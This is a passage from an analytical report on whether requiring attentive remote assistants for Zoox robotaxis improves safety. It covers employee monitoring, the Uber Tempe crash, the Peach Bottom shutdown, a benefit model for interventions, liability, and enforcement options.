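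Aich and colleagues found two air traffic control simulator studies, with 12 and 14 participants, in which the system changed the level of automation when a brain measure of workload or vigilance crossed a threshold. Neither study reported how often the measure raised false alarms. Aich and colleagues suggest giving supervisors the reason for each alarm, since they are unlikely to act on a warning they cannot interpret.

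### What monitoring costs the staff

A camera that measures an assistant's eyelids throughout an eight-hour shift also records their face. Heart data can reveal an illness, and questions about sleep can reveal a new baby, a second job or a medical condition. An assistant may reasonably accept a test of whether they can stop a car but object to a permanent record of their pulse.

In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples covering about 23,000 workers, Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress and had no measurable effect on performance. Workers viewed monitoring more favorably when it was open and less invasive. The samples came from many occupations, so the result may not hold for a safety job in which an alarm can wake someone up. Abe describes a more encouraging study, in which truck drivers performed better at night and slept more on their days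 off when they received feedback on their alertness.

Discipline affects whether monitoring works. Aurora has the non-retaliation policy Interiano described, and May Mobility calls its fatigue measures non-disciplinary. Tesla excuses operators who report fatigue, but it told Senator Markey that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An assistant who fears dismissal has good reason to hide tiredness, and one whose manager scores eye contact with the screen will learn to stare at it even when not paying attention.

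The law limits some methods more than others. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may require a current employee to take a medical examination only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An alcohol test counts as a medical examination, and a heart or brain recording could too, but a test for illegal drugs does not. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry.

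In the EU, data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a drowsiness camera is easier to justify than software meant to detect boredom. In Germany, a works council has a say over any technical device that monitors employees' behavior or performance.

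A company can reduce these drawbacks through how it designs the monitoring. The camera can process video at the desk to measure eyelid closure, then discard the video unless an alarm occurs. The first alert can go only to the assistant. Safety staff can keep individual results separate from personnel files, and managers can use them for coaching and scheduling, with exceptions for intoxication or deliberate cheating. Assistants should also be able to see and challenge their own data.

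### An illustrative scheme that a regulator could audit

The following scheme is hypothetical, and a trial would have to test its initial thresholds. It assumes 50 vehicles operating around the clock. On each eight-hour shift, ten assistants watch five vehicles each. Each assistant takes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, which requires an average of 1.2 relief assistants. The company employs three relief assistants per shift, so that two can cover breaks while one remains free for alarms.

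| Check | What the company does | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Asks about sleep in the past 24 and 48 hours; gives a three-minute reaction test and compares the score with the person's own average | Number of people tested, reassigned and sent home |
| Wakefulness | Measures eyelid closure and presence at the desk; alerts the assistant first | Alarms per shift, and the share that a second check confirmed |
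| Engagement | Asks a question about the vehicles at random times, about three per shift | Share of correct answers, and response times |
| Detection | Plants one danger per assistant per shift, at a random time, among uneventful phantom drives | Share of dangers stopped within 20 seconds, and needless stops per 100 hours |
| Handover | Transfers vehicles if an alert goes unanswered for ten seconds | Time until a colleague confirms control of all five vehicles |
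| Last resort | Makes the vehicles pull over where it is safe if no colleague takes them within 60 seconds | Every occurrence, with video |

The 20-second limit comes from the earlier estimate for five vehicles: up to 12 seconds unseen, plus about 7.5 seconds to understand the scene and send the order.

This center would produce about 2,700 planted tests in a quarter. If assistants caught 80% of them, the measured rate would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The regulator could also compare the hours of the shift, since each would have about 340 tests and a margin of about four points. A fall from 85% in the first hour to 70% in the last would clearly exceed that margin and be a reason to shorten the shift. The margin for an assistant who worked 60 shifts would be about ten points, too wide to justify dismissing anyone over a small difference.

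The regulator would supply some of the recorded hazards in sealed files so that the company could not train its staff on them. Inspectors would arrive unannounced, compare the duty roster with the login records, and choose a few quiet minutes to review. They would also ask one assistant to leave the desk without warning the others, then time the handover. NHTSA could add terms like these to Zoox's Operational Authorization.

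A company that uses only on-request assistance would need a cheaper test. It could plant requests instead of dangers, such as a recorded intersection with a light the software has already identified as red, and measure how fast the assistant answered and whether the answer was right.

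## What do recorded failures of supervision show?

Inattention is only one way supervision fails. An attentive person could probably have prevented the best-documented case, a death in Arizona in 2018. In other cases, the person on duty was dealing with the right vehicle but made a bad decision, or the vehicle got into trouble without alerting anyone. More attention does little to prevent bad decisions, and it makes up for a missing alert only if someone is watching that vehicle at the right moment.

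### The operator was looking at her phone

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an ADS struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to take over.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, studied the car's data and cabin video. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

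| Seconds before impact | The ADS | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Left a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact, and predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
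| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency, but held back from braking for one second and gave no alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the ADS changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime.

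The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired or impaired.

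NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. At full braking, the car needed about two seconds to stop from 44 mph. To stop before reaching her, an operator had to brake within 1.9 seconds after leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds after the ADS first detected her.

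A remote assistant would have had a much worse chance. Two seconds of reaction time plus a short link delay would exceed the 1.9 seconds available after the curve. The assistant would also have had to rely on video, and in the recordings from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night could see considerably better than the recordings suggest. A remote assistant can notice only what the screen shows, though newer cameras may perform better in the dark.

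### How Uber checked its operators

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator and a rule against using phones. Managers said they spot-checked the videos at random but could not document how often. They also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

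Managers were finding violators even though they did little checking, which should have suggested a wider problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017.

Inattention on this scale is easy to detect, and Uber had the necessary equipment but seldom used it. If an operator looks down 34% of the time, ten randomly chosen moments from one trip have a 98% chance of including at least one such look. Operators also had to glance at a tablet mounted above the place where the phone was, so a reviewer would have to watch a few seconds around each moment to tell a glance at the tablet from a look at the phone. The whole review would take a few minutes per operator.

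The company had removed other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two operators to one so that it could run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Working automatic braking would probably have saved the pedestrian even with the operator looking at her phone.

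The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Before the crash, operators could drive for up to ten hours.

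NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require safety assessments from companies that test automated vehicles, and check whether each company's plans included adequate monitoring of operators' engagement. Almost six years later, NHTSA did not explicitly require such monitoring in the published conditions of the Zoox letter.

### A nuclear plant shut down for inattention

Investigators in Tempe began examining the operator's attention after someone had died, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acted before any accident at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

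On March 24, 1987, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received information that control room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had been sleeping on duty. Cowgill, an NRC section chief, arranged for an inspector to be in the control room at nearly all times from March 27 (*Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List*, 1987). On March 31, the agency ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours. The other was already out of service for refueling.

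According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), members of the control room staff at a Philadelphia Electric Company nuclear plant, including shift supervisors, periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, especially on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The agency found that managers either knew and condoned this or should have known. The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* adds that operators sometimes left the control room area unattended, read material unrelated to the job or played video games. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

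Peach Bottom is a useful comparison because a reactor, like an ADS, has automatic protection. If certain measurements leave their safe range, the reactor shuts down without operator action. The NRC still treated inattention as a sufficient reason to stop operations, even though it had not caused an accident.

The agency's language in the shutdown order closely resembles NHTSA's in the attentiveness condition. The NRC expected operators to keep their "full attention" on the state of the plant without interruption and to be able to act in time. The NRC had issued more practical guidance in 1981 and repeated it in 1985:

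- operators must be alert and stay in their area until somebody properly relieves them;
- a shift change must include a formal handover, so that the new crew knows the state of the plant;
- the company must prohibit distractions such as television, games and reading unrelated to the job;
- only people on official business may enter the control room.

These points are easier to inspect than attention itself, because an inspector can see a television or an empty chair. But every plant had already received the guidance when the Peach Bottom crews were sleeping. In June 1985, an NRC inspector on a night shift saw an operator at the reactor controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep. The shutdown came 21 months later, and only after somebody had reported the wider pattern. Inspectors enforcing attentiveness can therefore witness a lapse without discovering that it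 is routine.

The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine at the time, and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. It had never before fined individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown lasted about two years and cost the company far more, about $250 million including plant modifications and replacement power.

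Current federal regulations require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a nuclear reactor is running. The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2008) announced the October 2008 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.114, which advises operators to stay where they can see the panels and give the reactor continuous attention. That year the NRC also adopted binding limits on working hours, such as a maximum of 16 hours in any 24. After decades of experience, the agency enforces precise limits on the conditions for attention but leaves much of the rest to guidance, supervision and professional standards.

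### Wrong answers from people who were engaged

In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco drove through a red light after a remote assistant gave it an incorrect instruction. A moped rider who had started into the intersection lost control, fell and slid, but did not hit the car (Brad Templeton, Forbes, March 2024).

The public accounts do not explain the assistant's mistake. The assistant may have misread the signal, seen a slightly outdated image or hurried. But the assistant was at least engaged enough to open the request and answer it, so the mistake looks more like poor judgment than inattention. Closer attention after the answer would have helped little. By the time the assistant had noticed the error and sent an order to stop, the car might have stopped in the middle of the intersection.

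On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus's warning signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered that they were not, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Because the car was stationary, the assistant could have looked for another ten seconds with almost no harm. A more careful person could have prevented this error, but the attentiveness condition concerns readiness to stop a vehicle, and this one had already stopped by itself.

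The assistant worked in Michigan, so NHTSA's new rule that all of Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States (Carrier Management, 2026) would not have prevented a mistake like this one.

Austin's school district had recorded more than 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since August 2025. Waymo recalled its software over the problem in December 2025, which suggests that in most cases the automated driving system made the wrong decision without input from a remote assistant.

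One remedy for wrong answers is to require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly clears the car once in 100 requests, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 requests. Their errors would not be fully independent, since a poor image could mislead both people, but a second assistant would still catch many careless answers.

Tesla's crashes under remote control involve steering a vehicle remotely, which is a different skill from staying attentive while it drives itself. In July 2025, according to the company's reports to NHTSA, a remote operator took over a robotaxi that was having trouble moving forward and drove it over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove a robotaxi into a temporary barricade at a construction site. Both operators were steering at the time, so they were presumably paying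 attention.

At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels about seven feet during a half-second delay, far enough to reach a curb or barrier before the operator sees how close it is. A slower speed, a better camera view or an automatic brake would probably have helped more than closer attention. Zoox largely avoided this problem because of NHTSA's limits on remote driving.

### A fire that the car did not recognize

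On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had yet marked it off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A TeleGuidance tactician, Zoox's term for a remote assistant, guided the car as it reversed, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three through-lanes. Nobody was hurt.

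This account comes from Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which the company filed on July 8 and revised on July 16. The location comes from The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*.

The attentiveness condition almost certainly applied. NHTSA's letter was still in force and covered Las Vegas. Zoox reported the event to the agency on June 25 under the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which the letter is part of. That was the fourth business day after the event, within the five-day limit for incidents without a crash or an injury. Some doubt remains because NHTSA withheld the list of vehicles the letter covered and could have amended the letter's terms in the meantime.

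NHTSA's Condition 13 also prohibited Zoox from operating the vehicles in heavy smoke. The letter allowed a temporary deviation when a vehicle needed one to react safely to unexpected conditions. That exception fits a car that has to drive out of smoke already surrounding it, but it fits less well when a car enters smoke because its software has not recognized it.

Zoox's recall report doesn't show whether the tactician was attentive. It mentions the tactician only after the car has stopped. The report doesn't include whether anyone saw the smoke beforehand, whether the car requested help or the tactician stepped in unprompted, how long the car stood in the scene, or how many other cars the tactician was covering. Zoox also left blank the form's field for the cause of the defect.

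NHTSA may know more, because under Condition 20, Zoox's monthly report for June, due on July 15, should have described any remote assistance in the event and given its start and end times. Zoox also had to keep video of the event for at least four months, until late October. Even with these records, an outsider could not fully judge whether Zoox complied, because NHTSA says it redacted restrictions on "the specific operational parameters for remote operations."

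A more attentive tactician could have helped stop the car in time if they were watching it and the smoke was visible from far enough away. If they were waiting for requests instead, they would have had nothing to respond to until the ADS detected a problem, however alert they were.

The recall report gives neither the car's speed nor that distance, so this example assumes that the car was traveling at 45 mph, the highest speed limit in the letter, and needed about 240 feet to brake. An assistant who watched only this car and needed 2.5 seconds to react and send the order could have stopped it before it reached smoke visible from about 400 feet away. An assistant watching five cars in turn might take nearly 20 seconds, so the smoke would have to be visible from about 1,500 feet. Smoke from a large fire is often visible from that far away, even at night if the flames light it, but smoke that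 drifts across a road from behind a building may not be.

By July 15, Zoox had updated the software on all 105 vehicles to improve their detection of heavy smoke. In the meantime, it had strengthened its existing measures to keep cars away from active fires, which it did not describe. Zoox reported no changes to its assistants' staffing, screens, instructions or training. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the agency's acknowledgment of the recall, concerns only the software.

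The recall documents unsurprisingly focus on code, since a recall corrects defects in vehicles and equipment. But the event also tested the attentiveness condition, and the public still does not know the result. Zoox's recall followed a warning from NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, that driverless vehicles were repeatedly interfering with first responders (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). NHTSA approved Zoox's commercial exemption about three weeks after the company filed the recall.

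### Why successful interventions leave so little evidence

If a Zoox tactician had noticed the smoke and stopped the car a block away, there would have been no recall and probably no news report. NHTSA's general reporting order for automated vehicles covers crashes, so a crash that an assistant prevents goes unreported. Zoox's monthly reports to NHTSA did not list unprompted stops separately either.

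Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash. In one, an oncoming car entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but NTSB could list the event only because the test car hit the parked one.

It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. If an assistant stops a car 300 feet from a flooded street, the ADS might have detected the water a second later. Finding out requires simulating what would have happened without the intervention, and the result depends on assumptions about how the ADS and everyone else on the road would have behaved. Companies have the data for such simulations but little obligation to publish the results. They may also be reluctant to publish them, since each necessary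 intervention is evidence that the vehicle could not handle the situation alone.

The most useful public figures are about drivers inside the car. In 2020, Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts that the drivers had probably prevented.

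The drivers prevented about one contact per 210,000 miles. At an average of 15 to 20 mph, a full-time driver would prevent one every five to seven years. Many of these contacts would have been minor, and Waymo's software has improved since, so useful interventions should now be even rarer. The drivers also had pedals and a direct view of the road, which a remote assistant lacks.

No comparable figure for remote assistants appears to be public, and without one, the recorded failures cannot show how well remote supervision works. If a company's assistants miss one danger in a year, the public record would look the same whether they caught one other danger or 99, though they would have caught 50% of dangers in the first case and 99% in the second.

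A company could easily collect the missing number. When an Uber operator took over from the ADS, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds, and one tap recorded whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. A remote assistant's screen could do the same after every unprompted stop. The company could then simulate the hazardous cases and report how many would have ended in a collision, a blocked emergency scene or no harm.

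## Does requiring attentiveness make the vehicles safer?

Requiring attentiveness probably makes the vehicles somewhat safer when trouble builds slowly, as long as assistants watch the vehicles and each covers only a few. It does very little to prevent sudden collisions. Needless stops cancel part of the benefit, and a company could lose the rest by relying on its assistants instead of fixing its vehicles.

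### The case for the requirement

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that Zoox's equipment exceeds federal equipment standards, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately, according to Carrier Management. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029, about six months after Zoox's exemption expires. No federal performance standard yet tests how well an ADS drives, so a person who can stop the car is one of the few safeguards NHTSA can require now.

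This safeguard matters most for errors that the ADS does not detect, such as driving into heavy smoke. Engineers can fix such an error once they know about it, but until then only a person is likely to notice it. Markey, a critic of the industry's secrecy, told NHTSA that remote assistants may be "an important redundancy mechanism", but warned that without proper oversight they can add new risks.

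Someone on duty can also halt the whole fleet. Zoox (2025) told NHTSA that it could resolve any safety concern swiftly and completely because it keeps direct control of its vehicles. According to Baker Donelson, the 2026 exemption requires a "kill switch", a way to order every vehicle to stop operating if there is an imminent safety risk. This is a good reason to have someone on duty, but a weaker reason to require their constant attention, because an assistant who had not been paying attention could still halt the fleet promptly after a phone call.

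A legal duty also lets a regulator act before anyone gets hurt, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. Uber had its own rule against phones, but no federal agency could have suspended its tests over the company's failure to enforce that rule.

Finally, the duty can slow a company's expansion while there is little evidence about how safe its cars are. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 50 cars would take 120 years to drive that far, and 2,500 cars would take almost two and a half. A company that must hire another assistant for every few cars will probably grow more slowly. But the duty has this effect only if NHTSA requires assistants to watch the cars, because a company whose assistants wait for requests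 can add many cars before it needs another person.

### The case against it

The main objection is that people are bad at staying attentive. They miss more the longer they watch, they trust automation that usually works, and they can look straight at a hazard without reacting. Requiring attentiveness does not by itself change any of this.

A second objection is that nervous assistants will order unnecessary stops. Robotaxis already freeze at busy intersections. An assistant who fears blame for a missed danger, but not for an unnecessary stop, would make that problem worse.

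The requirement could also become an excuse for weak vehicle design, as Uber's reliance on its operator was for the one-second braking delay. A company that must employ someone to watch its vehicles anyway may more easily persuade a regulator that a known weakness in its software is acceptable.

Cost is another problem. If an assistant costs $30 an hour and watches five vehicles, that adds $6 to each hour a vehicle drives, or 30 to 40 cents a mile at average speeds of 15 to 20 mph. Unlike on-request assistance, watching does not get cheaper per vehicle as a fleet grows, because the number of vehicles one person can watch stays the same.

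If remote watchers did as well as Waymo's test drivers around Phoenix, who prevented about one contact per 210,000 miles, each prevented contact would cost $63,000 to $84,000. The real cost would be higher, because remote watchers have less time to act and current software makes fewer mistakes. This is a strong argument against watching a large, mature fleet forever, but a much weaker one against watching a trial of 50 cars, where keeping ten watchers on duty around the clock would cost about $2.6 million a year.

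### A simple model of the benefit

Consider only the harm that results from errors the ADS does not recognize. The share of this harm that a remote assistant prevents is

share of errors noticed × share of those noticed in time × share of those in which stopping helps

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 equally harmful errors. The assistant notices 50 of them (0.5), notices 10 of those 50 early enough (0.2), and prevents harm in 6 of those 10 (0.6), which is 6% of the total harm.

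The last value is below one because stopping isn't always the right response. It doesn't help a car that has already stopped on a flooded road. Pulling over, which the attentiveness condition also covers, can be worse than staying put. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman recounts that the car had alerted the company's operations center but did not wait for a response.

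Perfect attention would raise the share of harm prevented from 6% to only 12%. When most errors are sudden, even an attentive assistant usually notices them too late. If trouble develops slowly, an attentive assistant might notice 80% of it in time instead of 20%. At the original level of attention, the assistant would then prevent 24% of the harm from slow trouble, and perfect attention would raise this to 48%. If slow trouble accounts for a quarter of all harm, the assistant prevents 10.5% overall without that improvement in attention.

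An assistant who only answers requests does much worse on this measure, because a vehicle does not request help with an error it hasn't detected. If riders or police officers report about 5% of these errors by phone, the assistant prevents 2.4% of the harm from slow trouble, a tenth of what a watcher prevents. The choice between the two readings of NHTSA's condition therefore matters more than how alert each assistant is.

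### Subtracting the needless stops

In the earlier signal detection example, a watcher who is reluctant to order a stop catches about half the dangers and orders five needless stops for every real danger that arises. A watcher who is quick to order a stop catches 80% of the dangers but orders 50 needless stops for every real one that arises. Suppose a needless stop does, on average, a thousandth as much harm as a missed danger.

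| Type of trouble | Watcher | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sudden | Reluctant to stop | 6% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Mostly sudden | Quick to stop | 9.6% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Slow | Reluctant to stop | 24% | 0.5% | 23.5% |
| Slow | Quick to stop | 38.4% | 5% | 33.4% |

When a danger arises suddenly, a remote assistant who is quicker to stop the vehicle catches more dangers but does slightly less good overall, because most of the additional dangers are caught too late and the additional unnecessary stops still cause harm. Being quick to stop is clearly better when the danger develops slowly.

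The results depend heavily on how dangerous a needless stop is. If a needless stop did a hundredth as much harm as an unrecognized error, which is conceivable on a fast road, the quick watcher would do more harm than good in both cases. The reluctant watcher would still help, but by only 1% for sudden trouble. A company could make needless stops less dangerous by telling assistants to prefer pulling over where there is space.

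All of these values are guesses, and nobody appears to have published measurements to replace them. A company could estimate the first two from planted dangers and the third from simulations.

### Who absorbs the blame?

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the occupants.

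One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel misled operators about whether a valve had closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots had to fly by hand. Elish argued that in both cases public accounts put too much weight on the operators' mistakes and too little on the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

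The Tempe crash only partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged only the operator, but she had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so she had more control than the people Elish had in mind.

A remote assistant who watches many cars cannot steer them, sees each one only part of the time, and does not choose how many to cover. If one of 50 cars drives into smoke, a duty to be attentive "at all times" makes it easy to say the assistant failed, even though nobody could have watched all 50.

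One good reply is that NHTSA's letter places the duty on Zoox and sets no penalty for the assistant, although the company could still discipline or dismiss the assistant. Another is that some assistants have real control. An assistant who tells a car that a red light is green has made the decisive mistake, and it would be odd to hold that person blameless in every case.

Koopman sensibly suggests that people on call should be responsible for being as alert as the job requires, but only within the limits of human ability, workload and staffing, which the company must manage. An assistant deserves blame for arriving drunk and evading the screening, but mostly not for missing a single car among 50.

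### Does a human overseer create false reassurance?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm works.

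His first criticism applies well to continuous watching but less well to other parts of the job. Many of the overseers he considered must judge a prediction about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and may never learn whether they were right. Recognizing smoke on a screen is much easier for a remote assistant who is looking at it, so the difficulty is mostly about time and attention.

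The second criticism partly applies. The public can read that an attentive person must be on duty but cannot see any test of whether that person would notice a danger. But NHTSA did not rely on the assistant alone. To grant the commercial exemption, NHTSA (2026) had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The attentiveness requirement can still be worth having despite its flaws, as long as nobody uses it to justify a less safe vehicle.

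Green proposed that agencies demand evidence that human oversight works before relying on it, and then let the public review the evidence. This would suit robotaxis well. For example, before letting Zoox exceed 50 vehicles, NHTSA could have required test results showing whether remote assistants, at the staffing level Zoox intended to use, noticed planted dangers.

### What the docket comments add

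In March 2026, NHTSA asked for public comment on Zoox's commercial exemption, including what terms it should impose. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) received 120 comments. They concern the commercial exemption, not the 2025 letter, but several bear on the same dispute. Reason magazine reported that supporters included cyclists, right-wing women's groups, road safety organizations and disability rights groups, while transportation unions objected.

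The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transportation unions, urged NHTSA to deny Zoox the exemption and write rules for the whole industry instead. If the agency granted it, the unions wanted Zoox to "maintain operational control of its vehicles at all times". They did not define operational control, which could mean that Zoox must always be ready to stop each car, or only that it must not hand its cars to another operator.

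The unions' requests for data are more useful. They asked for reports on Zoox's safety workforce and on any remote human intervention that accompanied a significant departure from expected performance. NHTSA could use those reports to begin to estimate how often assistants notice trouble and whether their actions help.

Among supporters, the R Street Institute (2026), which favors free markets and limited government, argued that NHTSA should judge safety outcomes instead of prescribing designs that assume a human driver. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, asked for transparent, objective criteria and for vehicles with appropriate redundancy and fail-safe behavior. Neither mentioned remote assistants, but their reasoning would count against the attentiveness condition, which regulates a person's state of mind and contains no objective test.

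Serious crashes are too rare to judge a small fleet by its results, so a regulator needs something else to check during the first years. Planted dangers are a compromise, because they let the regulator measure a result, the share of those dangers that assistants stop, without waiting for a crash.

Supporters of robotaxis can also favor strict oversight. The American Council of the Blind (2026) backed commercial deployment "under strict federal safety monitoring". Its members have much to gain from cars that need no driver, but a blind passenger may also depend more than a sighted one on a remote assistant to say why the car has stopped and whether it is safe to get out.

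### Can NHTSA enforce it?

NHTSA could easily prove some breaches, but others would be almost impossible to prove. The table applies the wording of the 2025 condition to a single assistant covering the whole fleet.

| Situation | Is it a breach? | Evidence NHTSA would need |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has left the building | Yes | Duty roster and login records |
| The assistant is asleep | Yes | Video of the assistant, or a witness |
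| The stop command does not work on some cars | Probably | A live test |
| The assistant is busy with one rider and cannot stop the other cars | Probably | Session logs and the roster |
| The assistant looks at a phone for five seconds | On a literal reading | Video of the assistant |
| The assistant is daydreaming at the desk | Yes | A missed prompt or planted danger, at best |
| The assistant is watching carefully but misses smoke | Probably not | None needed, since the condition requires attention and not success |

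NHTSA has general legal power to demand records from manufacturers, so it could request a recording of an assistant if Zoox had kept one. A condition requiring Zoox to keep such recordings for a few months would make the duty to stay attentive much easier to enforce.

The available penalties do not suit small breaches. NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke its permission. It could also argue that cars operating outside the conditions had lost their exemption, and seek fines under the general ban on noncompliant vehicles. Congress set those fines at up to $21,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation. Taking a fleet off the road because an assistant glanced at a phone would be out of proportion, so the agency's most useful power is to modify the permission. If tests showed that assistants were missing dangers, it could reduce the number of vehicles per assistant until the results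 improved.

The new exemption may have changed what counts as a breach. The law firm Baker Donelson summarizes its terms as providing continuous human oversight through trained remote assistants who are "available at all times". NHTSA's terms themselves may still use the word "attentive". If they now require only availability, an assistant who is available but not paying attention would comply.

### Who would be liable?

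An injured person would normally sue under state law and would not need NHTSA to act first. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. The attentiveness condition could help a victim argue that reasonable care required someone to watch, though courts in different states give different weight to a regulator's terms.

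Liability is harder to establish when several companies are involved. The company that runs the cars may blame the software, while the developer blames a remote assistant who works for a contractor abroad. Koopman gives the example of Oklahoma, where the law treats the ADS as responsible for breaking traffic rules. He argues that if an assistant in another country gave advice that led to a death in Oklahoma, nobody might be legally responsible.

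Koopman would make the manufacturer primarily responsible unless a remote driver was fully controlling the vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals. He would also require companies to log who took part in each remote interaction. The companies could then divide the cost among themselves without making the victim work out whose mistake it was.

Zoox is a simpler case because it designs the cars, owns the fleet and, at least under the 2025 letter, had to employ the assistants itself. It would be the natural defendant whether the software or the assistant was at fault. A victim might still have to prove that one of them was at fault, and would need Zoox's records to do so.

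### Comparing the alternatives

NHTSA could pursue the same goal in other ways. The next table applies the benefit model, again with illustrative values, to slowly developing errors that the ADS does not currently recognize.

| Measure | Noticed | In time | Response helps | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person watches five vehicles | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 24% |
| The same, with short rotations | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 29% |
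| Separate software flags trouble for a person | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 32% |
| The vehicle must detect its own limits | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 46% |
| Response-time target for requests | 0 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0% |

A vehicle that detects its own limits does best here because it monitors continuously, reacts at once and can brake, steer or pull over. It also needs no extra staff as the fleet grows. The value of 0.6 for noticing is the least certain, since engineers can only test for dangers they have thought of, but the vehicle would still do better than the watcher if it detected a third of these errors. NHTSA can verify the detection with repeatable tests, which it cannot do with a person's attention.

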